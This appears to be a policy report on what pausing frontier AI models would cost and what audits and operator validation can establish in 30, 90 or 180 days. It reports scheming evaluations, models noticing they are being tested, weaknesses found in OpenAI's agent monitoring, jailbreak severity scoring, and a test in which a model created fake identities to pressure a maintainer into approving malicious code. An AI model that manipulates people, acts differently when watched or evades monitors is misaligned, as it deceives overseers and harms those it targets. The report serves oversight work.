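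The FAA's failure is the most informative about cost. Instability spread to 17 of its 22 en route control centres at about 3:30 p.m., and air traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). But delays and cancellations continued for three days, affecting more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers (The Straits Times, 2026, *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*). The investment firm Bernstein estimated that the stop could cost the four largest US airlines $345 million or more (Vasile, 2026, *Ground Stop Could Cost U.S. Airlines Hundreds of Millions of Dollars*). Multiplying an hourly loss by the five hours of the stop would miss much of the cost, because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places long after the network recovered.

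JPMorgan's outage also affected customers of other banks, who had trouble sending money to Chase accounts even though their own banks' systems were working (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). If withdrawing AI slowed one large bank's checks on payments, its counterparties could have similar problems.

An air traffic network is much more essential than an AI scribe, so these losses are a poor guide to what a scribe is worth. They are better evidence of the danger of changing live systems in a hurry. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026), a former Pentagon official, recalls that his teams used to wait for others to install a patch first, to see whether it broke anything. He argues that teams can no longer wait, because attackers exploited the PHP flaws within days. A software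 vendor that had to replace a withdrawn model within hours would have to skip the same precaution in thousands of hospitals at once.

### Does holding back a model weaken cyber-defence?

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find software flaws, so a pause could leave dangerous flaws undiscovered. Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start. The project let about 50 organisations search their own software with the Mythos Preview model. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

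Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team considered the false alarm rate better than human testers'. In its own account, Cloudflare says false alarms were more common in code written in languages such as C, which give programmers direct control of a computer's memory. It also says it had to build several stages of checking to identify the real bugs.

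Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. An earlier search with the older Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes, according to Mozilla's account, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. On these figures, the older model found about 8% as many vulnerabilities as the newer one, compared with the 80% assumed for the hospital's notes. The comparison is rough because the searches covered different versions of Firefox and may have differed in effort. SecurityWeek reported that Mozilla's Bobby Holley also said an elite human researcher could have found every one of the bugs. But such researchers are scarce, and most hospitals could not hire one for a 90-day pause.

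However, finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it. By May, Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The backlog has grown since. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

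The count understates the project's usefulness. As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, the public record covers only open-source software and leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix quietly in their own products. But if maintainers have thousands of findings waiting, a 30-day hold on an even better model would hardly slow their repairs. It would delay repairs more at companies that can fix their own code quickly. Anthropic's customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a security tool based on Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. They would keep that tool during a hold on new releases but lose it if the model were withdrawn.

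Now would be an especially bad time to withdraw AI tools from banks. Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Mythos exposed, Forlini reports. If a regulator took the tools away, banks would still know about the flaws but have less help fixing them.

Supporters of a pause can reply that it could exempt vetted defenders, much as Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview did. In October, Anthropic combined Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and created three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). It also brought 11 firms into a new programme for defenders of industrial control systems, the computers that run facilities such as power plants (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*).

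An exemption for defenders would work well for a large bank, but less completely for a small hospital with no security team. The hospital benefits when its vendors use the model to find and fix flaws, but only once it installs their patches. Attackers use AI to work out which flaw each patch repairs, according to a Google report that Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe. The exemption could therefore leave organizations that are slow to install patches more exposed for a while. They would need help testing and installing updates as well as protection from the effects of the pause.

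### Debts that depend on AI

A halt could also hurt banks that use no AI, because the financial system has lent heavily to companies that build it. The Bank of England's Financial Stability Report of December 2025 warned that AI companies were relying more on debt to build data centres, and that losses on this lending could threaten financial stability if AI share prices fell sharply. The companies also depend on one another for money. For instance, a chip maker may invest in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's products.

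A short delay in sales should not by itself make these debts unpayable. At an assumed interest rate of 5%, each $100 billion of bonds costs about $420 million a month in interest, which the largest cloud companies can pay from their other businesses. A smaller company that borrowed to build a data centre for one AI customer would find it harder to make these payments. A pause limited to hospitals and banks would also leave developers with most of their other customers.

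Investors' expectations about what follows a pause matter more than a month's lost revenue. In its 2025 report, the Bank judged share prices to be stretched, particularly those of technology companies focused on AI. If investors saw a 90-day pause as the first of many, they would probably sell AI shares and bonds straight away, and pension funds and banks could lose more in a day than hospitals would lose during the whole pause. A fixed end date would reduce that risk. The pause would not be to blame for all of the fall, because overpriced shares are likely to drop sooner or later anyway.

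### Japan's nuclear shutdown

Japan's nuclear shutdown after the Fukushima accident is one of the best-measured cases of a country halting something essential. Before March 2011, 54 reactors supplied nearly 30% of the country's electricity. Utilities shut them down one by one for routine inspections, rather than all at once by government order, and then could not get approval to restart them. By May 2012 all of them were off. Two ran again for about a year, and then Japan had no nuclear power from September 2013 until August 2015.

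Japanese utilities could burn more imported gas, oil and coal as a substitute. The government put the extra fuel cost at about ¥3.6 trillion in the 2013 financial year, roughly $36 billion at the time. Part of that was due to a weaker yen and high fuel prices, but a country that needs a substitute urgently can't wait for better prices or exchange rates.

The health effects were less obvious. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions and that people used less power as a result. They estimated that this caused at least 1,280 additional deaths in cold weather in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014, more than the accident itself caused. He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, found that the government's campaigns to save electricity raised deaths on very hot days because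 people used less air conditioning. Both studies found deaths that a calculation of fuel costs would have missed, but neither settles whether the shutdown was a mistake, since keeping the reactors off also removed some risk of a second accident.

The shutdown also lasted far longer than a routine inspection. A new regulator started work in September 2012 and brought in stricter standards in July 2013, but the first reactor to meet them did not restart for another two years. Lawsuits and the need for local consent held up others, and utilities scrapped some reactors rather than upgrade them. By the end of 2025 only 14 had restarted.

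Most of the differences between AI and power plants make AI easier to halt. Clinicians can type notes themselves, but a city has no manual substitute for its electricity supply. A developer can also switch a model back on within hours, whereas a plant may need new sea walls before it restarts. An AI halt could still face the same legal and political delays. The cost formula multiplies everything else by the length of the pause, so if a 30-day withdrawal lasted a year, the hypothetical hospital group would lose about $22 million instead of $1.8 million.

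### Which form of pause costs least?

The hospital group example also allows a comparison of the three forms of pause. Suppose a freeze on new uses delays a function that would save two minutes on each of the 6,000 notes, and a hold on new releases delays a model that would save one more minute.

| Pause of 30 days | What the group loses | Invented cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal, no substitute | 10 minutes a note | $1.8 million |
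| Withdrawal, older model needs 20 days of testing | 10 minutes a note, then 2, plus the cost of switching | $1.82 million |
| Withdrawal, older model already connected | 2 minutes a note | $360,000 |
| Freeze on new uses | A new function that would save 2 minutes a note | $360,000 |
| Hold on new releases | A better model that would save 1 minute a note | $180,000 |

Withdrawal generally causes the largest losses, followed by a freeze and then a hold. The losses from a freeze or a hold are easier to bear than they look, because they are gains delayed by a month, and no clinician has to see fewer patients than before. A hold may cause even smaller losses in practice, since hospitals don't adopt every new model. The main exception is cyber-defence, where a hold can cause large losses unless defenders are exempt.

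If a good substitute is already in place, a withdrawal costs the group no more than a freeze, so preparation can matter as much as the form of pause. Twenty days' warning from the regulator would also help, because the group could test the older model while the scribe was still running. A 30-day withdrawal would then cost it $860,000 instead of $1.82 million.

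## What can an audit of a frontier model establish in 30, 90 or 180 days?

In 30 days, auditors can usually tell whether a model has certain well-understood dangerous abilities and whether its safeguards fail against ordinary attacks. In 90 days, they can also check some of the developer's claims against its records. Auditors can't currently certify that a frontier model is safe, whether they have 180 days or longer.

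### What auditors do

Auditors test for dangerous capabilities by giving the model tasks to attempt, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw, and recording how far it gets. They can do this over the network, as a customer would, but they also need a version with the safeguards switched off. Otherwise a refusal might hide what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

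To test the safeguards, auditors try to jailbreak the version that customers will get. Deciding how much a successful jailbreak matters is harder. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock requests that were probably harmless, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour. After the Fable 5 dispute, it began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. Without an agreed scale, auditors could find a jailbreak on the first day of a pause and have no basis for saying whether the pause should continue.

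Some auditors also look for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The safety lab Apollo Research lists four claims that a developer should be able to support, in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026):

- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers;
- strong tests find no tendency to do so;
- the model never tried it while the company was using it internally;
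- the company would detect reasoning about subversion.

Tests of the finished model mainly provide evidence about the tendency. To check the other claims, auditors need training data, logs of internal use and the model's unedited reasoning, which customers normally don't see.

Auditors can also examine the company itself. They read incident reports and release checklists, check who can access the model's parameters, and interview staff about how decisions are really made. This works best if the company has made promises precise enough to check, but most of the 12 developers assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) had not. The median score for the developers' safety policies, measured against 65 criteria, was 18%. Most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development,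 so an auditor could not tell whether the company had broken its promise.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Time needed | What auditors can see | What they can catch | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, over the network; some documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic safeguard failures | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
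| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training records; detailed safety documents; past incidents; staff across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff don't follow | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their internals; all relevant staff and decisions | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
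| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for anything they can't test from outside. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. For example, they might confirm that the company followed its own rules before a particular release.

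Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

A pause of up to 180 days could therefore allow an audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2, but both levels are better at catching mistakes than deception. This weakness matters because a developer loses sales every day its model is off the market, which gives it more reason than usual to present the model favourably. Brundage and colleagues suggest higher levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners, but a short pause is too short for audits at those levels.

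### What fits in each window?

An audit can answer a narrow technical question in 30 days. CAISI tested Fable 5's new safeguards within the 18 days between the government's order and its withdrawal. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research took three weeks to find weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected working systems, though METR has not verified this.

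Auditors can also review a company's written safety case in about a month. METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage and published its review on 12 March, 29 days after the date of the version it examined. Investigating a specific incident seems to take only slightly longer. Outside investigators, including METR, published findings about five weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face became public.

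The best guide to a 90-day audit is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and analysed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised the team. METR published the assessment on 5 November, 85 days after the work started.

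Even so, eleven weeks produced an uncertain answer to one main question. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. A regulator that wanted a verdict on cyberattacks, biological weapons, hidden goals and security within 90 days would need several such teams working at once.

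Apollo Research's current project would fit within 180 days but not 90. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months on questions about subversion. If that project is typical, a 180-day pause would leave about two months to fix any problems the auditors found and retest.

The table matches the four kinds of work to the three windows. The matches are inferred from these examples and the assurance levels, and they assume that auditors have access from the first day.

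| Work | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Run standard tests on one model | Repeat some of the company's own tests; try harder to draw out hidden abilities | Retest after major changes |
| Safeguards | Try common attacks; check one repair | Attack the complete product at length | Go through several rounds of repair and retesting |
| Hidden goals | Look for obvious signs in tests | Sample training and internal-use records | Study one model through training and internal use |
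| Security and decisions | Read documents; interview key staff | Compare policy with practice in a few areas | Cover more areas; check that the company has fixed problems |

Auditors may spend much of a short pause waiting for access. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators, and the company signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If a 90-day pause had begun with the same 65-day wait, the auditors would have had 25 days left. A regulator could avoid most of this delay by settling the terms of access before it needed a pause.

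Auditors also need time to set up tests that can't do damage, because a rushed test could cause the kind of incident the pause is meant to prevent. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to Anthropic's account, as summarised in Bot Mutiny. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

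### Why a clean result proves less than it seems to

Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and when they do, their good behaviour is weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. Apollo received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. It found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment "without substantial further experiments", according to a passage from Anthropic's safety documentation that Ivanov quotes.

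Auditors can partly get around this by studying records of real use or the model's internal workings. Both require deeper access and more time, so 30 days is probably too short for a convincing search for hidden goals.

Chance also limits what an audit can establish, even if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose a fraction *p* of all possible attacks would get past the safeguards, and auditors try *n* of them at random. The probability that every attempt fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 failed attacks, the auditors can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 1,000 would succeed. At that rate, an attacker who automated 10,000 attempts might still succeed ten times. Real attackers also look for weak points instead of choosing at random, which helps explain why Fable 5 was in dispute three days after its release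 despite thousands of hours of testing. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

A developer runs many versions of its models, including some adapted for particular customers, so a good audit result for the main product may not apply to the others. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an unchanged model can become riskier if the company relaxes a filter or connects a new tool. They think an audit's conclusions can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks".

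A hold on new releases helps because the developer can keep one version unchanged until the auditors finish. But the audit will start to go out of date once the model is on sale and the developer begins adjusting it. METR's outside reviews already lag well behind the models they cover. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November and assessed models as they stood on 15 July.

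### Who would do the auditing?

Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. CAISI's entire annual budget of $15 million would therefore pay for 25 to 50 AAL-1 audits or at most 15 AAL-2 audits. There are only a handful of frontier developers, but they release new models every few months, and CAISI has other work to do.

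Skilled auditors are probably scarcer than money. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo has committed six people to OpenAI until the spring. If a pause held back models from five developers at once and each audit needed six people, 30 experienced auditors would have to be free at the same time, many of them from the same few organisations.

Private money may eventually ease the shortage. The consulting firm Accenture is building up an evaluation business, and it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Spread evenly, each company's investment would be more than 13 times CAISI's present budget every year. New auditors will need good security as well as training. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public AI models, and a key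 to an unreleased model would be much more valuable.

This money creates a conflict of interest, because Anthropic will be paying a firm that evaluates it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company has said pooled or government funding would be better. METR accepts no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, though it used free access to the company's models. It still depends on Anthropic's goodwill, and noted that criticising the company's redactions could affect its future access. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

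A mandatory audit could reduce these conflicts if a regulator chose the auditors, guaranteed their access and paid them from a levy on all developers. Developers could not then shut out an auditor whose last report they disliked. The mandate would do less to reduce conflicts created by job offers. To address those, Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory waiting periods for people moving between auditing and industry.

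### Auditors who stay

Embedded evaluators, the outside experts whom Amodei wants inside every frontier company, are an alternative to a fixed audit period. They can follow a model from early training onwards and talk to the people building it. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version shortly before release could not have caught some recent incidents, which began much earlier in development. Evaluators who already know the company could also start investigating a new concern the same day, which might make a later pause much shorter.

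Anthropic had begun giving a METR team employee-like access by mid-October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

Anthropic has already used that power to redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its assessment of the company's speed, saying the information could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence that were missing, but outsiders can't check the reasoning and have to trust METR's judgement. This is still better than an earlier arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked on those terms,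 from a single document, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although Anthropic redacted nothing.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Altman had promised "employee-level" access, but the pilot appears to be much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, due to begin in early December 2026, on how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce will study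 at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo accepted a different restriction. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls well short of what Altman promised.

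OpenAI's assessors have barely started, so it is too early to say how well its programme will work. These arrangements deal mostly with what evaluators may see and publish, but Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in a company's decisions.

### Can an audit justify a short delay?

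Auditors have found problems worth a few weeks' delay to fix, including weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed part of that report and found in May that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. In its later review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator would want to know about a possible crossing before deciding whether to allow a model's release.

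Sceptics can reply that none of this shows a model to be safe. Sexton, who favours mandatory checks, calls a finding of safety "an assessment, not a scientific fact". The audits that could rule out most deception take years, and nobody can do the most demanding kind yet. A hospital may also treat a passed audit as a guarantee and check its own systems less carefully.

The sceptics are right that so short an audit cannot certify a model as safe, but a short pause can still be useful. Auditors can answer specific questions, such as whether a repair works or whether the company followed its own release rules, and the answers can change what a regulator does. They will be no closer to confirming that the model is safe after 180 days than after 30, though they may well have found more evidence that it is not.

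Thirty days is probably enough to examine a known weakness in a safeguard. Ninety days makes more sense if regulators doubt what a developer has told them, provided the auditors can see the developer's records from the start. The case for 180 days is weaker because the extra time mostly goes into studying hidden goals and retesting repairs, and embedded evaluators could do much of that while the model is being developed.

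## Could hospitals, banks and grid operators validate their own uses in time?

A hospital or bank that handles thousands of cases a day could find out in 90 days whether an AI system makes common mistakes in a particular task. It could not show that the system will never cause a rare disaster, and it probably wouldn't have enough qualified checkers to review all its uses in that time. Validation would be even harder for grid operators, because the emergencies that matter most to them may not happen even once in 90 days.

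### Why a safe model can be unsafe in use

Suppose a hospital uses a frontier model to sort patients' messages so that nurses read the urgent ones first. Even a model that has passed every audit and understands medical language very well could put a message about a heart attack at the bottom of the queue, because the hospital's software cuts off long messages and the patient mentioned chest pain at the end. The developer would never see this fault, and another hospital might not have it.

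The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other agencies in April 2026, warns that even a sound model can be highly risky "if it is misapplied or misused", and that similar models may carry different risks at different banks. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) stresses the value of evaluating medical AI locally.

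Operators must therefore do some of the validation themselves. A vendor can test shared features, such as how the product handles long messages, once for all its customers. But only a hospital can test the system on its own patients, record templates and staff. It often has to do so without access to the vendor's code and data, which may be kept secret.

### A validation, step by step

For the message sorter, a validation might go like this:

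1. List the uses. The hospital writes down what the system does, what it can read or change, and who relies on it. Sorting messages and answering them are separate uses, even if one product does both.
2. Set the acceptable error rate. Doctors decide before the test which mistakes count. They might accept one urgent message in 1,000 marked as routine, but many more routine messages marked as urgent, since those only cost nurses time. They also need to know how often nurses make the same mistakes now.
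3. Run the system silently. It sorts every message, but nurses don't see the result and work as before.
4. Compare the results. Experts examine the cases where nurse and system disagreed, plus a sample where they agreed, because both can be wrong.
5. Rehearse the fallback. Nurses sort messages by hand at full volume, with the software for doing so that they would have in a real outage.
6. Decide. The hospital rejects the system, approves it, or approves it with limits, for instance for adults only.

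*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a similar sequence for AI agents, in which the silent run precedes a pilot where a person approves each action. It also advises hospitals to consider revalidating whenever they change the model, the prompts or the system's permissions.

The silent run usually takes longest. A system that predicts how long young heart patients will stay at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital ran silently for six months, covering 1,052 admissions, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. *From prediction to practice* reports a 13-month silent run, covering 5,882 appointments, for a system that predicts missed MRI appointments. Neither team was working to a regulator's deadline, so both runs may have been longer than necessary.

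A hospital could save time by testing on stored records, but the results may overstate how well a system will perform in use. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer treatment. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of real cases a system finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The system scored 0.92 for detecting current side effects on 263 stored notes, and 0.72 on labels for current side effects in a three-month silent run on 884 new notes. The second score also covers harder judgements, such as the cause of the side effect, so the drop in detection alone is probably smaller. By the time the study came out in October 2026, OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6.

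*High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent run can't show how staff will use the output or whether it will save them work. Gallifant and colleagues therefore added a randomised study with 17 research staff. With the system's help, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds and staff agreed with one another more often, but their overall accuracy in grading the severity of side effects did not clearly improve.

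During a freeze on new uses, a hospital could run the message sorter silently and have validation results ready when the freeze ended. But if a regulator withdrew the model completely, the hospital would have nothing to test, so a withdrawal meant to allow validation would have to permit silent running.

### How many trials are enough?

The same statistical rule that limits auditors' tests of safeguards also limits a hospital's own trials. If a hospital sees no failures in *n* independent cases, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* (the "rule of three").

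| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | At 100 a day | At 1,000 a day | At 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 days | 30 days | 3 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 8 years | 300 days | 30 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 82 years | 8 years | 300 days |

To check that it would miss fewer than one urgent message in 1,000, the hospital needs a trial with 3,000 urgent messages. If it receives 1,000 messages a day and 50 are urgent, that takes 60 days. Counting all messages by mistake would make three days seem like enough.

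The times in the table are also optimistic because they assume no failures. A system that fails once in 20,000 cases fails half as often as a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure. A fairer test would allow a few failures and run for longer. Under the formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), such a system would need about 77,000 trials to show that it meets the limit. At 1,000 trials a day, that would take about 77 days of a 90-day pause.

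Somebody also has to check the results. At five minutes each, 30,000 cases take 2,500 hours, or a month's work for about 16 people.

Operators can't rely on developers' published tests in place of their own validation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined eight test suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts, and found none big enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. A model with that harm rate would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers on one well-known suite of 313 prompts.

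The rule of three also requires trials that are independent and representative of future use. North American reliability standards require transmission operators to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. An AI system that helped with these assessments would complete 3,000 trials in about two months, at 48 a day. But the grid at 2:30 p.m. looks much as it did at 2 p.m., so those trials would provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent ones. Trials from two mild autumn months would also provide little evidence of how the system would perform in an ice storm. The operator could replay data from past storms or simulate new ones, though it would have to show that the simulation was realistic.

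### Rare disasters and deliberate attacks

Testers would need to run more than 30,000 cases a day to show within a 90-day pause, by testing alone, that a system fails less than once in a million cases. At 1,000 cases a day, the test would take more than eight years, and the supplier would have replaced the model long before the test ended.

For rare disasters, it is usually more practical to limit what the system can do. A bank can let an AI agent make only small payments, so that even a bad mistake is bearable. It can also have a clerk approve each payment. If the agent proposes a wrong payment once in 10,000 cases, the clerk misses one wrong payment in 100, and these failures are independent, a wrong payment gets through once in a million cases. The bank could support both error rates with a month of testing in which the agent makes 30,000 correct proposals and the clerks catch all 300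 planted errors.

In practice, the failures are unlikely to be independent. An error plausible enough for the agent to make may also seem plausible to the clerk, and a clerk who has approved thousands of correct payments in a row may stop looking closely. The true rate could then be far higher than one in a million.

The calculation doesn't cover deliberate attacks. A fraudster who finds one form of invoice that fools the agent will send it repeatedly. Published attack tests are hard to convert into a failure rate for a similar reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that developers' results often count repeated attempts at one task, or tasks with up to 30 attempts each, and that neither count can simply be treated as a number of independent trials.

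### What do sector regulators require now?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including AI software that detects or diagnoses disease. Its three main routes have different usual targets for review time: 90 days for 510(k) clearance (devices similar to one already on sale), 150 days for De Novo (new types of low or moderate risk), and 180 days for premarket approval (the riskiest devices). These targets exclude time spent waiting for the manufacturer to answer questions. Reviewing one device can therefore take as long as the whole pause, and the manufacturer has to test it before the review starts.

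The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer describe in advance which changes it plans, how it will test them and what effects they may have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. This works well for foreseeable changes, such as retraining software on new scans. It is harder to write a plan for replacing a frontier model with a successor that doesn't exist yet.

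FDA authorisation also doesn't guarantee that a device helps patients. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues found that only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA generally does not review AI scribes that only draft notes, so hospitals have to judge those themselves.

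US banks have long had guidance on validating models, but a footnote in the April 2026 version excludes generative and agentic AI, the systems a pause would concern, as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks normally validate other models before first use, though they may start earlier if the need is urgent and they limit or closely monitor the model. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) confirms that it sets no enforceable standards. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that generative AI still falls under banks' general duty to manage risk.

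Bank regulators have begun to issue guidance on examining AI, though none of it binds the banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI examinations (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. Under the framework, banks may keep an inventory of uses, test how they would suspend a system and carry on without it, and monitor rare events as well as average performance (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*).

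Grid operators face binding rules that were not written for AI. Before changing software on the most important control systems, North American operators must test that the change doesn't weaken required security controls. An AI system could pass that test and still give bad advice about which power line to switch off.

### Europe's attempt to set a deadline

The European Union tried to make validation compulsory by a fixed date. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, places special duties on "high-risk" uses. These include sorting emergency patients, scoring people's credit and acting as a safety component in the electricity supply, but not detecting financial fraud.

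Companies that sell such systems must manage their risks, use suitable data for training and testing, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. They must also show that the system is accurate, robust and secure enough before they sell it. Organisations that use the systems must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the systems, and keep logs for at least six months. They must suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it is dangerous.

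Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for credit and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

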